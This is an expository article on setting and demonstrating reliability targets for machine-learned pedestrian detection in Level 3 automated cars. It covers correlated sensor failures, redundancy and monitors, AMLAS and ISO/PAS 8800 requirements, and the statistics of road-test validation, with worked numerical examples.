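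Gottschalk and colleagues tested how much separation helps by training image classification networks with different training data, architectures and starting values. They used small academic collections, including handwritten characters and simple photographs. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.6, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that they always failed together. If two pedestrian detectors each missed 5.8 × 10⁻³ of people with that correlation, both would miss the same person in about 3.5 × 10⁻³ of encounters, about a hundred times as often as independent detectors would.

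The researchers could reduce the average correlation to zero by changing what the networks were trained to minimise, but each network then made more errors. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still did not match independent systems. The figure of 0.6 is weak evidence about a camera and a radar in traffic, because these are preliminary experiments on toy problems, but the experiments do show that separate training does not guarantee independence.

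In Werling and colleagues' example, engineers train the camera, lidar and radar channels on independent datasets and check the training tools for errors that could affect all three. The channels could still share a weakness, because separate recordings from German motorways may all contain very few people on foot. Radar and lidar work on different physical principles, but their algorithms both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may overlook a person standing still beside a stranded car.

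Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, build their model from such physical causes. They record whether each measurement cycle of a sensor contains an error that matters for safety. The simplest statistical model would assume that errors in successive cycles are independent and always equally likely. Berk and colleagues reject both assumptions and separate the causes by how long they last:

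- A gust of rain, a low sun or an object that reflects poorly lasts a few seconds. It makes an error more likely in the next cycle once one has occurred. This is dangerous because a car can usually ignore an error in a single cycle but not one that persists.
- The general weather lasts for minutes or hours and raises or lowers the error rate for the whole period.

Berk and colleagues simplify the combination of data from several sensors to a majority vote, which fails when more than half of the sensors make an unacceptable error. Their model allows these errors to depend on one another. In a case study with synthetic data, they find that if the dependence is weak, engineers can feasibly demonstrate the system's reliability through testing.

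Shared conditions alone can make sensor failures strongly correlated. Suppose visibility is poor in 5% of encounters, and each sensor misses 6% of people in those encounters and 0.3% in the rest. Each sensor's average miss rate is still about 5.8 × 10⁻³, and the sensors fail independently within each condition. Yet two or more sensors miss the same person in about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, more than five times perception's share. Nearly all of these failures happen in poor visibility. Werling and colleagues address this problem by splitting the data by the common cause and estimating the failure probabilities separately for each condition. Engineers could also remove poor visibility from the operational design domain, provided the car can detect it.

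Comparing the sensors with one another on ordinary roads would be cheaper, because people would not have to label every object. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, using recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Their estimates could come close to the sensors' reliabilities but were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. The approach is also weakest where the car is most dangerous, because if all the sensors miss the same person, comparing them shows no disagreement.

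### Keeping the learned component's share small

Engineers can also arrange the system so that its safety depends less on machine learning. BMW's architecture partly does this. A comfort channel handles ordinary driving, and the three sensor channels intervene only if it does not react sufficiently to an obstacle. The comfort channel can therefore be complex without having to meet the safety requirement. But in Werling and colleagues' example, the sensor channels also use neural networks to track objects. They consider only the distance checks and the vote simple enough to treat as working exactly as specified.

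#### A conventional safety channel

A stricter design adds a channel without any learning, such as a lidar with hand-written rules that brakes for any solid object in the lane. If this channel missed one person in 500, the learned perception could miss one in 20, and the two together would meet the share of 10⁻⁴ if their misses were independent. The weak point is that both channels can miss the same person for a shared reason. If that happened with just 5% of the people the lidar channel missed, those encounters alone would use up the whole share.

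Using several channels requires extra hardware and causes more needless braking, because a simple rule cannot tell a child from a large piece of cardboard. The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour restricts how sensitive that rule can be. The channels don't necessarily become cheaper to develop. Werling and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 lets engineers lower a channel's integrity level only if that channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. A perception channel that sometimes misses people does not meet that requirement, so it has to keep its original level.

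#### A monitor with a fallback

A monitor, or guard, switches to a safer action when it detects a possible problem, such as an image unlike the training data. If it caught nine out of ten misses in time, the perception system could miss people ten times as often, in 10⁻³ of encounters, without exceeding the risk limit.

Monitoring makes the system less available because false alarms interrupt its use. With one false alarm every ten hours of driving, a driver who uses the system for 100 hours a year would be interrupted ten times a year, and some of those interruptions could end with the car stopped in its lane. Handing control to a driver who is reading e-mail is also too slow to save a person close ahead. Handover suits problems that develop slowly, such as dirt on a lens, but the fallback for sudden problems has to be braking.

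The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the function it replaces. Werling and colleagues describe a car that stops itself when its steering control fails. If the steering failed because the road was slippery, the brakes will be less effective too.

#### AI that only advises

Designers can leave the learned component out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents such a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen. One model estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. Operators can then act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If they don't, an emergency shutdown system that uses conventional logic closes the valves, regardless of what the AI predicted.

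Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, an AI model that predicts concentration is at usage level D if it is not part of the safety shutdown and cannot affect it. Developers can then apply existing safety methods to the shutdown. In tests on published measurements from a confined channel, the average error of the predicted concentration was a little under twice the precision of the sensors. Such errors matter less when the shutdown does not rely on the prediction.

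The drawback is that engineers cannot count the AI's benefit when they show that the shutdown meets its target. The shutdown has to meet the target on its own, and it is expensive and disruptive whenever it operates. The AI and the shutdown are also not fully separate, because Flehmig and colleagues let them use the same input. A hydrogen sensor that reads too low could cause errors in both. The design also requires somebody ready to act on the AI's advice, so it is unsuitable for a Level 3 car whose driver is answering e-mail.

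For the traffic jam, a conventional channel does the most to reduce what the learned detectors have to achieve, as long as it can stay within the limit on needless braking. A monitor is also useful when conditions change slowly.

### Separate budgets for data, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide an AI system differently, into its datasets, its hardware and its models. Each part has a risk budget, and the total may not exceed the sum:

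R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model) ≤ B(data) + B(hardware) + B(model)

Their software monitors a deployed system's inputs and actions, compares them with its own predictions, and estimates which of the three parts best explains any mismatch. It can then restrict the data, hardware or model that the system uses.

Their budgets limit expected harm, but engineers can try the same addition on the perception system's miss probability. Suppose they divide the limit of 10⁻⁴ into 4 × 10⁻⁵ for data, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for hardware and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the model, and the model uses 3 × 10⁻⁵. A gap in the training data alone adds 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a slower computer alone adds 1 × 10⁻⁵ because the detector receives fewer images of each person. Each part is within its budget when measured separately, and the total is 7 × 10⁻⁵.

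But a detector may need more images to recognise a kind of person it has rarely seen. If the gap and the slow computer together add 9 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4 × 10⁻⁵, the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and perception exceeds its limit. The additional 5 × 10⁻⁵ arises only when both problems are present. Fixing only the data would remove 8 × 10⁻⁵, and replacing only the computer would remove 6 × 10⁻⁵. These reductions add up to more than 9 × 10⁻⁵ because each includes the additional 5 × 10⁻⁵.

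Banerjee and Raju do not claim that the parts are independent or that anyone can identify their effects from behaviour alone. They assign interactions to the parts through the method used to rate and calibrate them, and they also allow for explicit interaction terms. In the example, assigning the whole interaction to data, hardware or both would exceed at least one budget and so reveal the problem. But the method of assignment would determine which team had to fix it, even if another team could do so more cheaply.

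Separate budgets can also lead engineers to reject a system that is safe enough. If data contributed 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the other two parts 1 × 10⁻⁵ each, perception would total 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is within its limit of 10⁻⁴, but the data would be over budget. The division is more useful for diagnosis after release, when engineers have to decide whether to collect more images or replace a computer. To decide whether the car may drive, they should measure perception with its actual data, hardware and model together and compare the result with the limit of 10⁻⁴.

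## Requirements for the machine-learning component

In the traffic-jam example, each sensor channel may miss at most 1.8 × 10⁻³ of the people in the car's lane, or about one in 550. To train or test a camera detector against that limit, the developer also has to know which errors count as misses, how early the detector must detect a person, and what mix of conditions and which people the limit applies to.

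### What counts as a miss

Some detection errors affect safety more than others. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is harmless because the car still brakes, but if the detector locates a pedestrian in the lane two metres to the side of where they are standing, the car drives on. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) similarly note in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that reading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph. Werling and colleagues therefore count errors of position and speed as well as missed obstacles, and measure the distance at which a sensor first locates an obstacle accurately enough.

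To avoid a collision, that distance must be at least

d = v² / 2a + v × T + e

where v is the car's speed, a its deceleration, T the delay before it brakes, and e a margin for imprecise braking. At 60 km/h, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², a delay of half a second and a margin of 2 metres, the detector has to succeed by about 30 metres. At 40 km/h, 16 metres is enough. A detector that first finds the person at 25 metres fails at the higher speed and succeeds at the lower one.

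Encounters in which a person steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h need a different rule. If the developer counted them all as misses, no detector could pass once more than one person in 550 stepped out that close. Leaving them out would allow a detector to take two seconds to find the people in most danger and still pass. A time limit avoids both problems, for example by requiring the detector to report a person within 0.3 seconds of their becoming visible.

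### Images and encounters

An accuracy score cannot replace these specifications. The car meets a person in its lane once every 10,000 hours. If each encounter lasts three seconds, a detector that never reports anyone is right more than 99.99999% of the time.

A score based only on images that contain people is better but can still mislead, because the images from one encounter resemble each other. If the detector misses a person crouching beside a wheel, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. Suppose the camera takes ten images of a person before the car reaches the 30-metre mark, and the channel reports the person once the detector has found them in three. The channel then misses the person if the detector fails in eight or more of the ten images. The table compares three invented detectors:

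| Detector | How its misses are spread | Images missed | Encounters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At random over all images | 10% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| B | Mostly at random, but it misses 1 person in 200 in 90% of images | 10% | 1 in 215 |
| C | It misses 1 person in 10 in every image | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Detector A misses far fewer people than the limit of one in 550 allows. Detector B misses two and a half times as many as the limit allows, and C more than fifty times as many. A fourth detector that missed a random 20% of images would miss one person in 13,000, making it about 60 times safer than B despite having twice B's error rate per image.

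The choice of score also affects what developers improve. If the detector finds a crouching person in three images instead of two, the channel reports somebody it would have missed. Finding an easily visible person in ten images instead of nine doesn't change what the channel reports, but a per-image score counts both improvements equally. Developers therefore need test data made up of whole encounters, and a limit on the share of encounters missed.

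### Averages over conditions and people

Even a rate per encounter can hide dangerous weaknesses. If 20% of encounters happen at night, a channel that misses 0.5 × 10⁻³ of people by day and 7 × 10⁻³ (one in 143) at night averages exactly the limit of 1.8 × 10⁻³. If 1% of the people in the lane are children, a channel that misses 5% of children and 0.13% of adults also stays just within the limit, although a child is almost 40 times as likely as an adult to go undetected.

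The higher miss rate at night affects the vote between sensors. If all three channels have these day and night rates, and 5% of their misses are shared by all three, two or more channels will miss the same person in about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. This exceeds perception's limit of 10⁻⁴, even though each channel meets its own limit on average. With miss rates of 1.5 × 10⁻³ by day and 3 × 10⁻³ at night, perception would be just within the 10⁻⁴ limit.

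Offsetting higher risk at night with lower risk by day is easier to defend than offsetting higher risk to children with lower risk to adults. Many of the same people travel both by day and at night, so they gain in one condition what they lose in the other, but a child gains nothing from a detector that is especially good at finding adults. The developer can reasonably average risk over conditions, with a ceiling for the worst one, but should set a separate limit for each group of people that needs protection.

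Engineers also have to find out which conditions affect the component's performance. Werling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects a stopped vehicle, depending on the vehicle's position and angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. When they change one factor at a time, 100 experiments show no clear effect of the angle. When they test all 16 combinations, 96 experiments show that the angle matters. The first series missed the effect because it varied the angle only at the lower of two speeds, and in their model the angle matters only at the higher one. Similarly, a pedestrian detector might work in darkness or with dark clothing, but fail when the two occur together.

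### From system requirements to model requirements

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument for a learned component. It has six stages, which run from defining the component's role to deploying it. Requirements take shape in the first two stages and affect the data in the third:

1. The team starts from safety requirements for the whole system, including criteria for acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving these criteria from an existing system, from standards, or from experts and users who know the setting.
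2. The team decides what the learned component must contribute, without yet mentioning machine learning or any metric. One example requires that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. The team can ask less of the component if conventional components or people provide a backup.
3. The team translates this into requirements that developers can test on a model. *Performance* requirements set measurable levels, such as locating a feature within 5 pixels of its true position. *Robustness* requirements cover variation, such as finding a person in any pose and in all the lighting that the system will meet.
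4. The team validates these requirements by checking that a component that fulfils them would make the system behave safely. Experts can review the documents, or engineers can simulate a system that obeys the requirements and observe what happens.

The third step is difficult because people usually leave many of their expectations unstated. A human driver decides in the moment what risk is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that once a learned component takes over such judgements, developers and domain experts have to decide during design what risk is tolerable.

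Their examples also show why validation is necessary. One requirement is that every bounding box the model produces shall be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A model could meet this requirement by drawing boxes half the right size, or by drawing none. A tolerance of 5 pixels may also be too loose. On a flat road, with a camera 1.3 metres above the ground and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5-pixel error in locating a person's feet can make someone 30 metres away appear almost 34 metres away.

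In another example, the component must identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues do not derive this figure from a rate of injury. If accuracy means the share of people found, the component is allowed to miss 7% of them, almost 40 times the limit for the traffic-jam channel. If accuracy also counts empty images, the component could miss more than 7% and still meet the requirement.

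For the camera channel, a requirement that avoids these problems could read:

> The channel shall report a person in the car's lane no later than the point at which the car must react, which is 30 metres away at 60 km/h, and shall give the person's position along the road to within 1 metre. If the person first becomes visible closer than that, it shall report them within 0.3 seconds. It may fail in at most 1.8 × 10⁻³ of encounters with adults and at most the same fraction of encounters with children, each averaged over the expected mix of daylight, night and tunnels. At night it may fail in at most 3 × 10⁻³ of encounters. The encounters shall include people who stand, crouch, lie on the road or use a wheelchair. The channel may raise at most one false alarm in 13 hours.

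The false-alarm figure comes from the earlier calculation for two sensors out of three. Meeting the 0.3-second limit depends on the car's computer as well as the model, so engineers have to test the complete component.

#### Requirements for the data

The third stage of AMLAS turns the model's requirements into data requirements. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the traffic jam example, the images must come from a camera at the right height, cover day, night and tunnels, be labelled correctly, and include enough children.

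The kidney model that Hawkins and colleagues describe shows what happens without a requirement for balanced data. The AI company DeepMind trained it to detect acute kidney failure on data in which 93.6% of the patients were men. If such a model were right for 95% of men and 70% of women, its accuracy would be 93.4% on similar data but 82.5% in a hospital with equal numbers of men and women.

Developers count misses by comparing the detector's output with the labels, so wrong labels can make the count wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of majority vote. If the people labeling the traffic-jam recordings overlook one person in 500, and the detector overlooks the same people, the measured miss rate will be too low by 2 × 10⁻³, which is more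 than the entire limit.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds and presupposes

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. Werling and colleagues explain that it shifts attention from program code to the data and tools used for training. It covers the choice of AI technology, the data, and the verification and validation of the system. BMW's engineers follow it when they develop learned components. However, the standard does not recommend different methods for different automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), as ISO 26262 does for conventional software. A developer therefore cannot tell from an ASIL how much more care to take over the training data for a pedestrian detector than for a less critical component.

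ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already used the two older standards to turn the vehicle's risk limit into error rates or other measurable targets for the AI component. Werling and colleagues' main objection is that neither standard adequately explains how to do this for Level 3 cars.

A guide to components has to take some things as given, and AMLAS makes the same assumption, but it requires developers to record the assumption and the safety case for the whole system to justify it. Without such a record, a carmaker could ask a supplier for a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians because earlier contracts used that figure. The supplier could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully, meet the target, and still deliver a detector that misses 28 times as many people as is acceptable for the car.

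### Reliability weighted by use

Dong and colleagues try to cover every step from identifying hazards to measuring a failure probability. Their main case is a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. They begin with a *hazard and operability study*, in which experts ask what would happen if each data flow in the system were "too late", had the "wrong value" or had "no value". For example, if the object detector misclassifies a cable, the path planner receives a wrong value and may steer the robot too close to it.

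Dong and colleagues link each cause to its consequence through a chain of events and combine the chains into a fault tree. In their example, the top event is a robot failing to keep a safe distance from the equipment it inspects. Engineers would then divide a tolerable probability for this event among the components by trial and error. The probability assigned to misclassification would become the detector's target.

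The paper gives no such value for the robot. It proposes basing the system's limit on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but records of that performance may not exist, and it urges the industry to start collecting them. The case shows how to structure the calculation, but not that a detector met a target derived from acceptable harm.

To estimate a classifier's reliability, Dong and colleagues combine its behaviour in small regions of possible inputs with the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use:

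1. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. They estimate the probability Op that an input in use falls into each cell.
3. They test many slightly different inputs within a cell to estimate the probability λ of a misclassification there.
4. They multiply the two probabilities for each cell and add the results:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

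In the simplest test, each input is a point in a square divided into 62,500 cells. A plain average over the cells gives a misclassification probability of 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it during use raises the probability to 0.49%, because errors are concentrated where inputs are common.

The error rate on separate test data was 1.8%, almost four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the model's robustness, but their method may also overlook some errors. If a cell contains no labeled data, they take the model's most frequent answer as the correct one, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell appears to be right. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong if the model performs very badly in some regions, and suggest having people label more data.

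Photographs vary in too many ways for anyone to test every cell, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of small regions. They applied this method to two standard image collections, the underwater robot's detector for six objects, and a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. In each case they compared normal training with *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool the model.

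Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification probability for the image collections and the underwater robot, although it made the underwater detector less precise on ordinary test images. The loss was much larger for the wheeled robot. Its mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.99 to 0.80. Scores for individual signs varied widely, falling to 0.52 for the one-way sign but staying at 0.98 for the cross sign. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can reduce reliability if it lowers ordinary performance too much.

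Weighting by use is valuable for the traffic-jam car, but the method gives a probability per image and assumes that successive images are independent, so detectors A, B and C would all score 10%. Developers could avoid this by treating a whole encounter as one input, but they would then have far fewer inputs for estimating the profile.

### Shifting conditions and retrained models

A trained network that does not learn on the road gives essentially the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so its failure probability depends on how often the car meets scenes that the network gets wrong. A probability estimated from past driving may therefore not hold in the future. For example, the channel with miss rates of 0.5 × 10⁻³ by day and 7 × 10⁻³ at night has an overall miss rate of 1.8 × 10⁻³ when 20% of encounters happen at night. If that share rises to 40%, the overall miss rate rises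 to 3.1 × 10⁻³ without any change to the software. If roadside workers start to wear a new kind of protective clothing, nobody knows the miss rate for them.

Retraining strengthens the sceptic's case, because it can change the network's response to every image. Suppose a new version misses 0.05% of adults instead of 0.13%, but 8% of children instead of 5%. Its average miss rate falls from 1.8 × 10⁻³ to 1.3 × 10⁻³, even though it is more dangerous for children. Engineers and regulators could not learn this from the old version's test results. On this view, a precise number makes them confident in a quantity that may have changed by the time they read it.

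Defenders of the number can reply that releasing a car always means accepting some miss rate, even if nobody writes it down. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions such as temperature, and engineers state those conditions when they use the rates. The limit of 1.8 × 10⁻³ comes from the risk boundary and the design of the car, so a retrained detector still has to meet it, but new evidence is needed to show that it does.

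Engineers can renew some of that evidence with little effort. If they know the miss rate in each condition, they can recalculate the average when the mix of conditions changes, such as when more driving happens at night. Dong and colleagues propose updating the operational profile with data from use, which does not require people to label every image, and watching for sudden changes. BMW's engineers monitor their cars on the road and can temporarily switch the system off on certain stretches. They also keep the sensor recordings from test-track experiments so they can run new software on them without repeating the experiments.

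Validation recordings become less useful if developers use them to choose between versions. A team that tries twenty retrained detectors and keeps the one with the best score may pick one that happens to suit those recordings. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting developers' access to validation data.

Retraining can also undermine the limit itself, which assumes that 5% of each sensor's misses are shared by all three. If engineers retrain all the channels on images of the same few accidents, their misses may overlap more. If the shared portion rose to 20%, perception would miss 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ of people, almost four times its limit, even though each channel still missed only 1.8 × 10⁻³.

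The case for using a measured miss rate is stronger than the case against it when the detector version is fixed and the test data cover the operating conditions. No miss rate is meaningful for new kinds of people or scenes, so engineers have to rely on other safeguards there, such as a conventional sensor channel or a narrower operational design domain. The developer should therefore record when a figure stops being valid. For example, a detector that misses 1 × 10⁻³ of people by day and 3 × 10⁻³ at night stays within an average limit of 1.8 × 10⁻³ as long as no more than 40% of encounters happen at night. Above that share, or after any retraining, the team would have to show again that the detection channel meets its requirement.

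## Showing that the boundary is met

Besides showing that the detector meets its own limit, the developer has to show that the whole car severely injures or kills no more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ people per hour. The most direct way is to drive the car in traffic jams for long enough and count the severe injuries and deaths.

### Driving without an injury

Suppose the car's true injury rate is exactly at the limit A. If injuries happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none in τ hours is e^(−A × τ). The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable probability that a car this dangerous passes by luck, sets the chance equal to α and solves for the length of the test:

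τ = −ln(α) / A

Betschinske and colleagues trace this formula to the emergency-braking example in ISO 21448. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the validation target is 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁸), or 60 million hours without a severe or fatal injury. A hundred test cars that each drove 2,000 hours a year would need 300 years to reach that target. Validating the fatal limit would take about 900 million hours.

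A lower confidence level shortens the test. The target is 92 million hours at 99% confidence and 20 million at 63%, but at 63% a car exactly at the limit would pass by luck 37% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues find no required confidence level in ISO 21448. They say the standard's example uses 67%, although the 4.6-fold increase they calculate for 99% fits a starting level of 63%.

A pass at 95% confidence means that a car exactly at the permitted injury rate would pass only one such test in twenty. It does not mean that the car is 95% likely to be safe enough. Cars safer than the limit often fail. A car with half the permitted rate has a 22% chance of completing 60 million hours without an injury, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A test that allows up to ten injuries is fairer, because the car with half the permitted rate would pass it 77% of the time,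 but it takes 340 million hours.

The developer must also choose the test's length in advance. Suppose somebody is injured during the 60 million hours, and the developer extends the test to 95 million, which would have been the right length if the test had allowed one injury from the start. A car at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

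### Smaller targets and their assumptions

The requirements derived from the boundary are much easier to test than the boundary itself:

| What the developer tests | Limit | Target without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal injuries caused by the car | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 60 million hours |
| Needless hard braking | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours |
| Failure to brake for a person in the lane | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter | 15,000 encounters |
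| Misses by one sensor channel | 1.8 × 10⁻³ per encounter | 1,700 encounters |

A hundred test cars could cover the 300,000 hours in a year and a half, but the encounters would take much longer to collect on the road. The car meets a person in its lane once in 10,000 hours, so 15,000 encounters would take 150 million hours, longer than testing for injuries directly. Even 1,700 would take 17 million hours. The smaller figures therefore help only if the developer can stage the encounters on a test track or find them in recordings.

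The mix of staged encounters must match the mix the car meets in traffic. Suppose the car fails to brake for 1% of people who are crouching and never fails for anyone else. If 10% of the people it meets in traffic are crouching, it fails in one encounter in 1,000, five times the limit. But if only 15 of the 15,000 staged encounters involve a crouching dummy, the car has an 86% chance of passing without a failure. The encounters must also be independent. The formula greatly overstates the evidence from 15,000 runs with the same ten dummies on the same piece of tarmac.

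A pass also covers only one hazard, which accounts for 10% of the boundary. To convert a braking failure rate into an injury rate, engineers still rely on estimates of how often people stand in the lane and how badly a collision hurts them.

The sensor target also depends on the assumption that no more than 5% of each channel's misses are common to all three channels. If each channel passes at 95% confidence, the developer can be only 85% confident that all three meet their limits. Raising the combined confidence to 95% takes about 2,300 encounters per channel. Even then, the channels could share more than the 5% of misses the engineers assumed.

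### What testing cannot show

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered rates like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even thousands of computers running in parallel would need decades. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot avoid this by combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because nobody can assume the programs fail independently. Showing that they do by experiment would, they argued, take as long as testing the combined system.

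Littlewood and Strigini show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, if an observer knows nothing else about a system, t hours without a failure give only about even odds of another t hours without one. A fleet that has driven for a year without an injury therefore supports a prediction for roughly the next year, not the next thirty. They also examined other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with earlier products, and found it too weak to support a much longer prediction.

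Their arithmetic still holds. Later researchers have mostly looked for stronger evidence to add to the tests. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which some of them used Bayesian statistics to combine knowledge about a car's components with its road-test record. That paper left open where the knowledge would come from, and they developed their method for measuring the reliability of learned classifiers partly to supply it.

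Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident in a modern aircraft that happened because engineers failed to check the system against its safety requirements, although the checks are mostly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. They trace the failures of modern aircraft to flaws in the requirements. This record is a good reason to trust the process, but it accumulated only after the aircraft were in service. It also applies poorly to learned components, as does aviation's software standard.

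Independent failures are more plausible for different sensors than for different programs, but Butler and Finelli's objection still applies. Showing that the sensors miss the same thing rarely enough takes about as long as testing the whole perception system.

### Ten ways to shorten road tests

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving that the formula demands. They judged each on four criteria: whether engineers can calculate the saving, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing before anyone can use the approach, and whether a tester needs to know how the system works inside. The weaknesses in the table condense their assessments:

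| Approach | How it saves driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the acceptance criterion | Tests for hazardous behaviour, which may be more frequent than harm | Overlooked dependencies between the factors |
| Decompose the hazardous behaviour | Counts a frequent precursor | Data from older systems may not apply |
| Use redundancy | Tests each channel separately | Failures that the channels share |
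| Lower the required certainty | Accepts lower confidence or a smaller safety factor | Hard to justify |
| Test sequentially | Continues after a failure without starting again | Guarantees depend on correct set-up |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge | No standard way to express that knowledge |
| Choose high-yield routes | Drives where failures are likelier | No worked-out correction for the bias |
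| Analyse extreme values | Extrapolates from near misses | Depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Replay old recordings | Avoids new driving | New sensors would have recorded something different |
| Test selected scenarios | Concentrates on relevant situations | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

All ten approaches have substantial shortcomings, and none can fully replace driving on real roads. Lowering the required certainty barely belongs on the list, since Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who proposes it and warn that others could see it as negligence. They describe their ratings as subjective. The car supplier Continental funded the work and would benefit from shorter tests, which makes the negative conclusion more credible.

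The finding matters particularly for Level 3 cars, for which the usual formula gives test distances too long for anyone to drive. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests that such cars need about as much road testing as current driver assistance systems. Most of the evidence would then have to come from sources other than road testing.

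#### Decomposition

The conversion from injuries to braking errors already decomposes the acceptance criterion. Engineers can go further and split the hazardous behaviour itself. For example, an emergency braking system must wrongly predict a collision before it brakes unnecessarily, and most wrong predictions don't lead to braking.

Suppose the traffic-jam car makes 100 wrong predictions in 10,000 hours. At 97.5% confidence, the true rate is below about 1.2 × 10⁻² per hour. To keep needless braking below 10⁻⁵ per hour, at most about one in 1,200 wrong predictions may lead to braking. Showing this at 97.5% confidence requires about 4,500 wrong predictions, none of which causes needless braking. The two results together then hold with at least 95% confidence.

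Collecting 4,500 wrong predictions on the road would take 450,000 hours, longer than the 300,000 hours of the direct test. The method saves time only if the engineers can collect the wrong predictions another way, for example by running the new software on recordings from older cars, so that they need just the first 10,000 hours of new driving. But they would also have to show that the old recordings produce the same mix of wrong predictions as the new car, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct for a difference.

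#### Sequential tests

In a sequential test, the developer checks the results continuously and stops as soon as they favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Abraham Wald developed the best-known version. Suppose the first hypothesis is that the car is exactly at the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the second is that it is five times safer. The developer accepts a 5% risk of passing a car at the limit and a 10% risk of rejecting the safer one. Without any injuries, the car passes after 72 million hours. Each injury adds 40 million hours to the test, and the car fails if the second injury happens within the first 24 million hours.

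This is longer than the fixed test of 60 million hours, but the car that is five times safer than the limit has about a 90% chance of passing, compared with 55% in the fixed test. The developer does not have to start again after one unlucky injury. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the minimum length would be shorter than the fixed test only if the developer accepted at least a 92% risk of rejecting the safer car.

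The choice of hypotheses can also undermine the test. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published method that compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one. The method needs less driving, but it no longer keeps the chance of passing an unacceptable system within the stated level. Both hypotheses have to be at least as strict as the limit.

#### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what engineers believe about the injury rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If they use a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, they need the same 60 million hours. With another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, they need only 38 million, because it gives more weight to rates near zero. Since this reduction comes from the choice of prior and not from new evidence about the car, Betschinske and colleagues recommend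 the flat prior unless engineers can justify another.

Evidence from an earlier model can justify less testing of a new one. If the earlier model drove 40 million hours without an injury and the new model were equivalent, another 20 million hours would be enough. But equivalence is hard to establish, because a small change in software can alter a car's behaviour considerably. Engineers might count half of the earlier hours, or a tenth, and there is no standard method for choosing the fraction.

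#### Simulation and near misses

Replaying recordings through new software, as BMW does with its test-track data, can also replace repeated road tests as long as the sensors stay the same. A camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different images. The supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details.

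In scenario-based testing, engineers list the situations in the operational design domain, estimate how often each occurs, simulate the car's response and add up the expected failures. They can simulate a person stepping into the lane thousands of times in a day. But they can cover only a finite number of speeds and distances, so they have to assume that the car behaves similarly at the values in between. A car that stops in time at 40 and 50 km/h might still fail at 45, for example if the software switches between two braking strategies there. Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that this assumption does not hold in general. Engineers also need road data to find situations missing from their list.

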